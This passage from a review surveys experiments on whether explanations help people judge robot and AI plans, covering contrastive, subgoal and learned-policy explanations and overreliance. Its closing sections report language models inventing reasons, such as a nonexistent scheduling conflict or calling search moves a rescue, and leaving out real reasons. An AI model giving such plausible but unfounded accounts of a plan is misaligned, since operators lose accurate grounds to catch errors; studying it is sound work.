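Schneider and colleagues don't find the poor final judgements entirely surprising, because neither method is designed to assess whether a plan is the best one. They call for other techniques to assess this, and for longer studies in the field. They didn't measure confidence. Someone who was certain the plan was correct gave the same answer as someone who had run out of ideas and only hoped it was, so the study can't show whether the people who fixed the most errors were also too sure that they had found them all.

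## Studies of people judging whether a robot's plan is right

People who repaired plans with CE-MRS or CMAoE rarely knew whether any errors remained. Few other multi-robot studies test whether people can tell good plans from bad ones after an explanation, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with a single robot or a computer adviser. In the experiments where explanations most clearly helped, the explanation gave people a fact they could compare with something they already knew.

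### Checking the robot's priorities

A planner that balances several goals can choose a bad plan because it weighs those goals differently from its user. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested whether people notice this. Their simulated robot delivers a package in an office building. Its planner picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of travel time, expected number of collisions and intrusion on private areas.

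To explain the route, the software looks for alternatives that do better on one of the three measures, for instance by solving the problem again with a shorter travel time required. It keeps only routes that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another. A template then states what each alternative would improve and worsen, and adds that the robot decided the improvement wasn't worth it. Unlike a CMAoE user, the person doesn't have to think of a foil.

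As a hypothetical example, suppose an alternative route is 300 seconds shorter but adds 0.4 expected collisions. If the person values a second at $1 and avoiding a collision at $500, the alternative saves $300 and costs $200, so the robot has chosen the wrong route for this person. If a collision costs $1,000 instead, the alternative costs $400 and the robot is right. A person can do this sum without understanding the planner, and the result can contradict the last line of the template.

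The experiment used data from 99 online workers. Each worker received a list of prices, judged whether each of three routes was the best available, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Half of all the routes shown were the best under the worker's prices, and the rest came from a planner with different, randomly chosen weights. All the workers saw each route on a map with its three figures, and 50 of them also saw an explanation with one to three alternatives.

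Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Odds are not probabilities, so this doesn't mean people were right 3.8 times as often. The published regression implies roughly these figures for a typical participant.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right about a route that matched the priorities | 68% | 89% |
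| Right about a route that didn't match | 44% | 75% |
| Average confidence, matching route | 2.83 | 3.25 |
| Average confidence, route that didn't match | 2.82 | 3.24 |

The regression assumes that explanations changed the odds equally for both kinds of route, and Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant evidence against this. On these figures, people accepted more good routes and rejected more bad ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. This is some of the best evidence that a contrastive explanation can improve detection.

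Confidence also rose, by 0.42 points on average, and much of the increase was justified. But people were as confident about routes that didn't match as about routes that did, even though they misjudged the mismatched routes more often. Without explanations, they missed more than half of the bad routes while rating their confidence at 2.8 out of 4.

Sukkerd and colleagues don't report confidence separately for wrong answers, but it can be roughly estimated from their combined score, which counts each confidence rating as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong. Half the difference between average confidence and average score, divided by the share of answers that were wrong, gives the average confidence in wrong answers. This comes to about 2.8 without explanations and a little over 3 with them. People gave far fewer wrong answers with explanations, but those who still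 answered wrongly were probably at least as confident as those who did so without explanations. The estimate with explanations is based on only about 30 answers, so it could easily be off by a few tenths.

The method should work fairly well for an allocator with the wrong priorities. An operator who has just been ordered to stay hidden could benefit from knowing that a boat would arrive 5 minutes later than a drone but be harder to detect. She wouldn't have exact prices for delay and detectability, though, and an alternative for a whole team could change many assignments at once. The method would help less if the data were wrong, as with an outdated no-fly zone. The experiment didn't test this, because its figures were always correct.

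The group without explanations saw no alternatives. As with the IMPACT screens, the extra facts may explain most of the benefit, and a plain table of two or three routes might have helped as much as the template.

### Noticing a step that serves the wrong purpose

Chernova's lab, which later helped develop CE-MRS, tested explanations from an adviser that was sometimes wrong (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022, *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*). Participants played a game in which they had to cook several meals and deliver each one on time. An adviser called Manager Molly suggested the next step. The researchers made about 15% of the suggestions bad by replacing the best step with one for a later meal. They told participants that Molly might be wrong and asked them to spot her bad suggestions.

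Three groups of 15 people used this unreliable adviser. One group saw only the suggested step. Another also saw a causal chain, which explained how the step made later steps possible. The last group saw the step and its subgoal, which was the meal that the step helped prepare.

| | Step only | Step and causal chain | Step and subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good suggestions | Similarly high | Similarly high | Similarly high |
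| Avoided bad suggestions | Less often | Less often | Most often |

The subgoal group was significantly better than both other groups at avoiding bad suggestions in one of the two games (p < 0.05), but not in the other. With 15 people per group, only a fairly large difference would have reached significance.

The subgoal explanation worked because every bad suggestion Molly made was a step for the wrong meal, and the subgoal named the meal. Someone due to make soup next only had to notice that the step was for sushi. A causal chain makes the mistake less obvious, because slicing the fish does make it possible to prepare the sushi later, even if it is the wrong time to slice it.

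Twenty other people watched videos of the game and chose between the three kinds of advice. They liked subgoals best, but significantly preferred causal chains to suggestions alone. A designer choosing between those two by preference would have added the causal chains, even though they didn't help people avoid bad suggestions. The videos showed only correct steps, so the viewers had no reason to think about errors.

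An allocator could also label each assignment with its purpose, for example "drone A surveys the bridge so that the ambulance can reach the casualty". An operator who knows that another team has already rescued the casualty would see that the survey is unnecessary. But the label wouldn't help her decide whether drone A or drone B should do the survey, since the purpose is the same for either, and it wouldn't reveal a mistyped speed.

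Das and colleagues counted a bad suggestion as avoided if the person did something else, whatever the reason, and they didn't measure confidence. In a final game without Molly, people who had seen subgoals from the unreliable adviser delivered their meals with less delay than people who had seen only its suggestions, so they seem to have learned more about the task. Similar learning could help an operator judge a plan, because someone who understands the mission has better expectations to compare the plan with.

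### When the robot has the better map

In both of these experiments, the person had the information needed to correct the software. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite case in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Participants acted as the commander of a search and rescue operation and had a map from before the disaster, while the robot inside the building had an up-to-date map. The best route on the robot's map could look like a detour on the commander's, or appear to run through a blocked corridor.

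The explanations were corrections to the commander's map. Some listed every difference between the two maps, and others gave the smallest set of corrections that proved the route was the best. A third kind gave only the corrections that affected the route's steps. These showed that the robot could follow the route, but on some maps they didn't prove that no shorter route existed.

Each of the 27 participants saw 12 maps and judged whether the robot's route was optimal or just workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and none for skipping a map. The researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, though none of the routes were impossible. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $10.

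People who asked for explanations gave the right answer in the great majority of cases, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. However, this was a weak test of whether they could catch a bad plan, because the right answer was always "optimal" when an explanation was complete. Someone who accepted every such explanation as proof would have made no mistakes. The incomplete explanations were a better test, because people had to notice that the corrections hadn't proved the route optimal on some maps, and most of them did. Chakraborti and colleagues had no group without access to explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's answers.

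In the no-fly example, the operator has newer information than the software. The same kind of explanation could still reveal the error, perhaps better than "5 minutes more" would. If the software reported that her map lacked a no-fly zone on B's route to task 2, she could reply that the zone was gone. But the software would first need a record of what was on her map, which it had in the experiment because the researchers had drawn both maps. She would also have to treat the correction as open to dispute. The participants had no reason to do so, because the robot's map was always right.

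### More trust and the same number of survivors

Two student theses from Delft University of Technology studied people supervising rescue robots but did not test whether these people judged each piece of advice correctly. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent’s Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), 46 students and recent graduates led a simulated search and rescue mission. The robots sometimes acted on their own, sometimes gave advice and sometimes asked for it, and always gave explanations.

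One group received explanations whose style varied at random. The other group received the styles that people in an earlier survey had ranked highest for a team leader. These were usually an explanation naming the most important factor, alternating with either a contrastive explanation or a statement of the robot's confidence.

| | Random styles | Preferred styles | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
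| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | Yes |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | No |
| Situation awareness (out of 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | No |
| Times people followed the robot's advice | 6.17 | 4.70 | Yes |

In this experiment, people who got the preferred styles trusted the robots more but followed their advice less often. Kap suggests that they may have understood the robots better and so made more informed decisions. That is possible, but the thesis doesn't report how much of the rejected advice was bad, and the group didn't save significantly more people. The awareness scores are hard to interpret because the questions were easy and everyone scored above 60.

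*The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (Wu, 2024) found a different pattern with 40 students. All of them saw how much each factor, such as the number of victims, contributed to the robot's decision. Half also saw which factors would have had to be different for the robot to make the opposite decision. Adding this contrastive explanation raised trust in the robot's capacity from 5.38 to 5.82 out of 7. Students overrode 1.6% of the robot's decisions with it and 6% without it, but this difference was not significant (p = .092).

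Wu reads the lower rate as a possible sign of better understanding, but the rate would also be lower if people had stopped checking. The experiment needed to include decisions known to be wrong to distinguish these explanations, as the studies by Sukkerd and Das and their colleagues did.

### When checking is worth the effort

A leading explanation for these mixed results is that people check advice when checking seems worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice. A person can do the task alone, verify the software's answer or just accept it. Each option has drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes, and benefits, such as a reward for being right. People weigh these, not necessarily consciously, and pick the option that seems best.

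An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes verification cheap enough to compete with blind acceptance. In a simplified version of this account, let p be the chance that a plan is bad, L the loss that a check would prevent and k the cost of the check. Then checking pays if

p × L > k

Suppose a bad plan wastes an hour and a check always catches it. If three plans in eight are bad, as in the IMPACT experiments, a check saves 22.5 minutes on average, so a 20-minute check is worthwhile. If one plan in a hundred is bad, a check saves 36 seconds on average, so even a two-minute explanation takes more time than it saves. In a rescue, the loss from a bad plan, L, could be far greater than an hour's delay, so a much longer check might be worthwhile.

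Chakraborti and colleagues' game had similar trade-offs. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, and asking for an explanation lost 5 points. If we ignore the 400-point penalty, asking improved the expected score when it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. People asked about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already the best on their own map. The researchers attribute this to the caution their scoring encouraged and to the difficulty of judging a route by eye.

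Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

| What the researchers changed or measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones |
| Difficulty of the explanation (two experiments) | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more |
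| Payment for a right answer | Overreliance fell as the payment rose |
| Money people would give up for an explanation | People valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the task was harder |

The first result is explained by how much effort an explanation saves. In a hard maze, checking the AI's answer with an explanation takes much less effort than finding the exit alone. In an easy maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can read the explanation, so it doesn't make checking easier.

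Vasconcelos and colleagues use this to explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed calories for each ingredient, and checking that list is about as hard as making the original estimate.

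The account also fits Sukkerd and colleagues' results. Without an explanation, people have to search a map to find a better route, but an explanation reduces the check to a few multiplications. In the restaurant game, people only had to read the name of a meal.

### Evidence that explanations also persuade

If checking takes the same effort with and without an explanation, the account predicts no change in overreliance. Yet in some earlier experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone. One proposed reason is that people trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation. Another is that they anchor on the answer and adjust too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that trust may matter but don't test it.

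Benk and Miller's 2026 word-puzzle study also suggests that explanations work by persuasion, since they shifted people's threshold but not their accuracy. The Australian experiments on vehicle choice also fit the account poorly. If transparency sped up decisions by making checking easier, people should have caught more wrong advice, although they may have used the effort they saved to agree faster.

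The Australian group's 2025 results only partly fit the account. It explains the demand for transparency on difficult missions, but not why larger penalties had no effect when higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. The account seems to describe one real influence on checking, but it doesn't predict very well when that influence will be strong enough to matter.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before an explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer correct answers. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If an operator approves dozens of plans a day, catching a few errors may not justify a delay on every plan, and she might look for a way to skip it.

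A more basic limit is that some answers are hard to check however good the explanation is. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Unlike questions about a photograph of a meal, mazes are unusually easy to verify, because anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it reaches the exit.

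Fok also distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Rates of correct rejection measure only the outcome. An operator who accepts a bad plan without checking has made a mistake when judged by outcome, but her strategy may have been sensible if the allocator is right 99% of the time and every check takes an hour.

### Which parts of an allocation are cheap to check?

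Some mistakes in an allocation are as easy to check as a path through a maze. If a plan sends a drone without a stretcher to a casualty, the operator can find the mistake by checking the drone's equipment. A solver failure is also easy to show if the operator's alternative plan (the foil) turns out to be better. Showing that no better plan exists is much harder, because finding that one foil is worse doesn't rule out other alternatives.

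For a simple assignment problem, however, software can produce a short proof. In the original two-drone example, the proof uses the numbers 4 for task 1, 5 for task 2, 0 for drone A and 2 for drone B. For every pair of a drone and a task, the two numbers add up to no more than the flying time.

| | Sum of the two numbers | Flying time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| A, task 1 | 4 | 4 min |
| A, task 2 | 5 | 5 min |
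| B, task 1 | 6 | 6 min |
| B, task 2 | 7 | 12 min |

Every plan uses each drone and each task once, so it must take at least 4 + 5 + 0 + 2 = 11 minutes. The allocator's plan takes 11 minutes, so no plan can be shorter. An operator can check this with a few additions, and four drones with four tasks would need 16 comparisons. If each drone takes several tasks and their order matters, there may be no proof short enough to read.

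The proof relies on the times in the table, but it shows how much each one matters. It holds as long as B needs at least 7 minutes for task 2, the same threshold as before. An operator who compares the sums with the system's times will find nothing wrong. If she knows that the no-fly zone is gone and that B needs only 6 minutes, she can find the error by checking that one number, because the last row no longer holds.

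## Explaining teams of robots that learned their behaviour

An operator can question B's flying time of 12 minutes only because the allocator keeps a table of these times. A team that learned its behaviour by trial and error may have no such table, bids or explicit plan. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, robots try actions, receive rewards when they complete tasks, and gradually change their behaviour to increase those rewards. The result is a policy, a function that takes the current situation and returns a probability for each possible action. The policy may contain no entry for "B does task 1", since the allocation emerges as the robots choose one action after another.

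The usual way to answer "why not A?" is to force A to take task 1 and solve the rest again, as CMAoE can do. A learned policy has no obvious place to add that requirement without retraining the robots, but software can still run the policy many times and describe what the team does. Boggess, Kraus and Feng began with questions about single decisions in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and later moved on to whole missions.

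### Checking a proposed order of tasks

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) lets the user propose which robots should do which tasks, and in what order. In the paper's example, robots II and III fight a fire, then robots I and II remove an obstacle, then robots I and III rescue a victim. The user asks why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first, with robot I then rescuing the victim alone and the fire being fought last. She can also leave tasks out of her proposal, and the robots may then do them at any point.

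The software runs the policy and builds a simplified model of the team's behaviour. Each state in the model records which robots have completed which tasks, and the links between states record what happened next and how often. The user's proposal becomes a logical formula:

P>0 [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇τ₃))]

Here τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are the proposed steps, ◇ means "eventually", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". The formula is true if at least one path through the model contains the steps in that order.

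If the software finds such a path, the answer is yes. If it doesn't, the team might still be able to follow the proposal, because the model contains only behaviour from the sampled runs. The software therefore runs the policy again, starting from the states that best match the proposal so far. If it still finds no path, it looks for reasons.

The software takes the first step that fails and compares the states in which robots completed that task with all other states. It finds a minimal condition that separates the two groups, and a template turns this condition into a sentence. The software then corrects the failed step and rechecks the proposal, repeating the process until the proposal works. In the example, the user learns that the robots must deal with the fire before the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.

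These sentences claim more than the method can establish. "The robots cannot remove the obstacle" suggests a physical barrier, perhaps the flames, but the evidence shows only that the robots never removed the obstacle first in the sampled runs. They may be unable to do so, or they may have happened to find a rewarding routine during training that started with the fire, and kept to it.

A "no" is also only probably right. If the robots do something in one run out of a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 ordinary runs. A "yes" is certain, but the behaviour may be rare, and the user still doesn't learn whether her order would be better or worse than the team's.

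Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations on 88 people. For each question, participants saw the team's plan, a proposed plan that wouldn't work and an explanation of why. They then judged whether a third plan would work. On average, they got 3.1 out of 4 questions right with the new explanations and 0.6 out of 4 with a method adapted from single-robot work.

The average score of 0.6 out of 4 is far below the 2 that guessing between yes and no would have given. Participants could answer "not sure", which may account for some of the gap. But the older method explained only the first failure and could miss the need for robots to cooperate. In the published example, the third plan has robot I rescuing the victim alone, and the older explanation leaves out that the robot needs help. The study therefore shows that people can apply a rule they have just read and do badly without it.

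People rated the new explanations significantly higher on four of seven measures, including understanding and satisfaction. Ratings for completeness weren't significantly higher, even though the older explanations left out facts that participants needed. Boggess and colleagues suggest this was because participants didn't know how many failures there were to explain. People repairing plans with CE-MRS similarly couldn't tell how many errors were left.

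### When each robot has its own policy

In that method, one policy controls the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers robots that each have their own policy, see only their surroundings and share no clock. Suppose robot 1 does task A, robot 2 does task B, and they then do task C together. We can tell from their separate records that A and B both came before C, but not whether A or B came first.

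The software summarizes each run as a Hasse diagram, in which every task appears once, labelled with the robots that did it. An arrow leads from each task to the next one the same robot did. Where robots share a task, their sequences meet. The software then deletes any arrow between two tasks that a longer chain of arrows already connects. If no chain connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

For nine robots and seven tasks, one of these diagrams had only eight nodes, while the robots' separate charts had 534 in total. However, each diagram covers a single run, and the charts covered 100. Each of those runs produced a different diagram, so an operator who looked at two or three would have seen little of what the team might do.

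The software can also answer three kinds of question by comparing many runs.

| Question | What the software looks for | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do robots 2 and 4 do task C? | Conditions that held when they did C | A must be complete, and B may need to be |
| Why don't they do C when only A is complete? | Conditions that held when they did C but are missing here | B may need to be complete |
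| What do the robots do after C? | Tasks that came directly after C, and tasks whose order is unknown | D and E, and possibly B |

The word "may" is better than the earlier method's unqualified "cannot", but an explanation can use it too often. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, an explanation of when the robots did a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

Boggess and colleagues tested the diagrams and the answers separately. They presented the diagrams as tables of assignments and lists of ordering rules.

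| | Proposed orders (2023) | Summaries | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 20 | 21 |
| What people had to work out | Whether another plan was feasible | Which robots do which tasks, how likely this is and in what order | Whether robots would complete a task, or which tasks could come next |
| Right with the new method | 3.1 of 4 | 4.25 of 6 | Significantly more for all three kinds of question |
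| Right with the older method | 0.6 of 4 | 3.1 of 6 | Significantly fewer |
| Measures with significantly higher ratings | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The older method was again at a disadvantage in the last study because one question asked for every task that could come next, while the older explanations listed only the tasks certain to come next. People rated the new explanations higher on how well they conveyed the robots' reliability and trustworthiness, although those explanations did not compare the team's choices with better ones.

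### Predictable but wrong

All three studies tested whether people knew what the team would do, but not whether they could judge if that was the right thing to do. Suppose the two drones had learned their behaviour in a simulation that still contained the no-fly zone, and now always send B to task 1 and A to task 2. An accurate summary would tell the operator this, and she could then predict the next mission well enough to get full marks in a study like these. But she wouldn't learn that swapping the drones would now save a minute, and there would be no 12 on the screen to make her suspicious.

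The reward can be wrong too. If the designers rewarded every rescue equally, the team might reach the nearest casualty first and leave the most badly injured until last. An explanation based on the team's behaviour could describe this pattern correctly without mentioning the reward that caused it.

Predicting the robots' behaviour is still useful to an operator who has information they lack. If she has read that they always fight the fire first, and she hears that somebody is trapped behind the obstacle, she can intervene before they set off. None of these studies tested whether people would object to flaws in a team's learned behaviour, or compared people's confidence in their right and wrong answers.

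### Explanations written by language models

A language model can put an allocator's results into words, or it can write the whole explanation itself. If it is given both plans for the original two-drone table, it might write that B would need 12 minutes for task 2, so a swap would add 5 minutes. Without those figures, it might write that B's sturdier frame makes it better suited to task 1. Both explanations sound reasonable, but only the first is based on the allocator's computation.

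One way to tell them apart is to change B's 12 minutes to 6, solve the problem again and ask for a new explanation. Text based on the computation should change, while the mention of the sturdier frame might well remain.

Contrastive questions are especially risky here because they imply that a reason exists. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model only a university degree plan and its data, and asked why a course wasn't in semester 3. The model replied that moving it there would break the timing of prerequisites. The move would have been just as good, and their constraint-based method correctly found no conflict. Two drones can easily be equally good choices for a task, and the right answer to "why not A?" is then that A would do just as well.

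Even when the model is given the real reasons, it may leave some out of its explanation. When Lera-Leri and colleagues supplied the conflicting constraints as a plain list, the model's text included 64% of them in degree planning and 69% in project scheduling. Supplying them as a graph raised this to 84% and 85%, but about one reason in six was still missing, and a missing reason could be the one an operator would have recognised as wrong. These percentages don't count any false reasons the model added. The researchers used GPT-4o, chosen in March 2025, and newer models may do better.

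Sometimes the language model allocates the tasks itself. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) describes a system that prompts the model to act as an expert using "judgment and reasoning, not formulas". The prompt lists each robot's chance of success at the task, and the model chooses a robot and writes a justification. An operator could check the percentages quoted in the justification, but there is no separate calculation to show whether they determined the choice.

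### Can people spot an invented reason?

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes software that explains a robot's current action. The software fits a decision tree to the robot's observed behaviour, then gives a language model the rules that lead to the action and asks it for an explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested the software with a simulated rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims.

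In one test, the robots searched every room before rescuing anyone. The researchers picked 20 moves that would have looked the same if the robots had been rescuing people as they went. GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly 18 times with the rules and never without them, because without them it explained the moves as part of a rescue. It made the same mistake about robots that ignored victims and followed a fixed route. An operator urgently needs to know if a robot is ignoring victims, but from GPT-4's explanation she would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

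The rules only approximate the policy, since the tree imitates its behaviour from the outside. Zhang and colleagues say such explanations are not guaranteed to reflect how the robot decides.

They then asked 29 people to predict a robot's next move before and after reading an explanation, and to mark anything in it that was false or illogical. Explanations based on the rules multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation. But people's judgments about whether an explanation contained invented information were not significantly related to whether it did.

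Zhang and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to settle whether people can reliably detect invented information, although they conclude that people can't. Based on the published standard error, an invented statement could have multiplied the odds of a mark by anything from about a quarter to 10. The interviews are more worrying, because some participants noticed that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy and still liked it as much as the accurate one, or more, since it might have been true of a different robot.

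### Better wording and better decisions

Even when a planner supplies the reasons, fluent wording may please people without helping them much. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals that couldn't all be met. A planner worked out which goals conflicted, and either a language model or a set of templates put the answers into words. People scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates. The difference was not significant, but people rated the language model's explanations as significantly more helpful.

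Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the model's summaries were correct, but they checked 100 of the users' questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other cases, it mistook a new question for a follow-up and answered without consulting the planner. Even a system designed around real computations can therefore sometimes give answers that aren't based on any.

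People may not work out the reasons for an allocation by themselves either. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people shared a job with a robot. When the system assigned the tasks, only 31% could identify the factors it had used, and 30% said they hadn't paid attention to them. When people gave voice commands, which a language model turned into priorities, everyone knew that the commands had affected the allocation, but that was a much easier question because they had just given the commands themselves.

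Other researchers have left user tests for later. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes explanations that a language model rewrites from a structured store of facts, and leaves experiments on trust and collaboration to future work. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) lists explaining route changes to dispatchers as a task for future systems. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) presents a system that turns one written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, and proposes a user study to measure error detection, planning time and workload.
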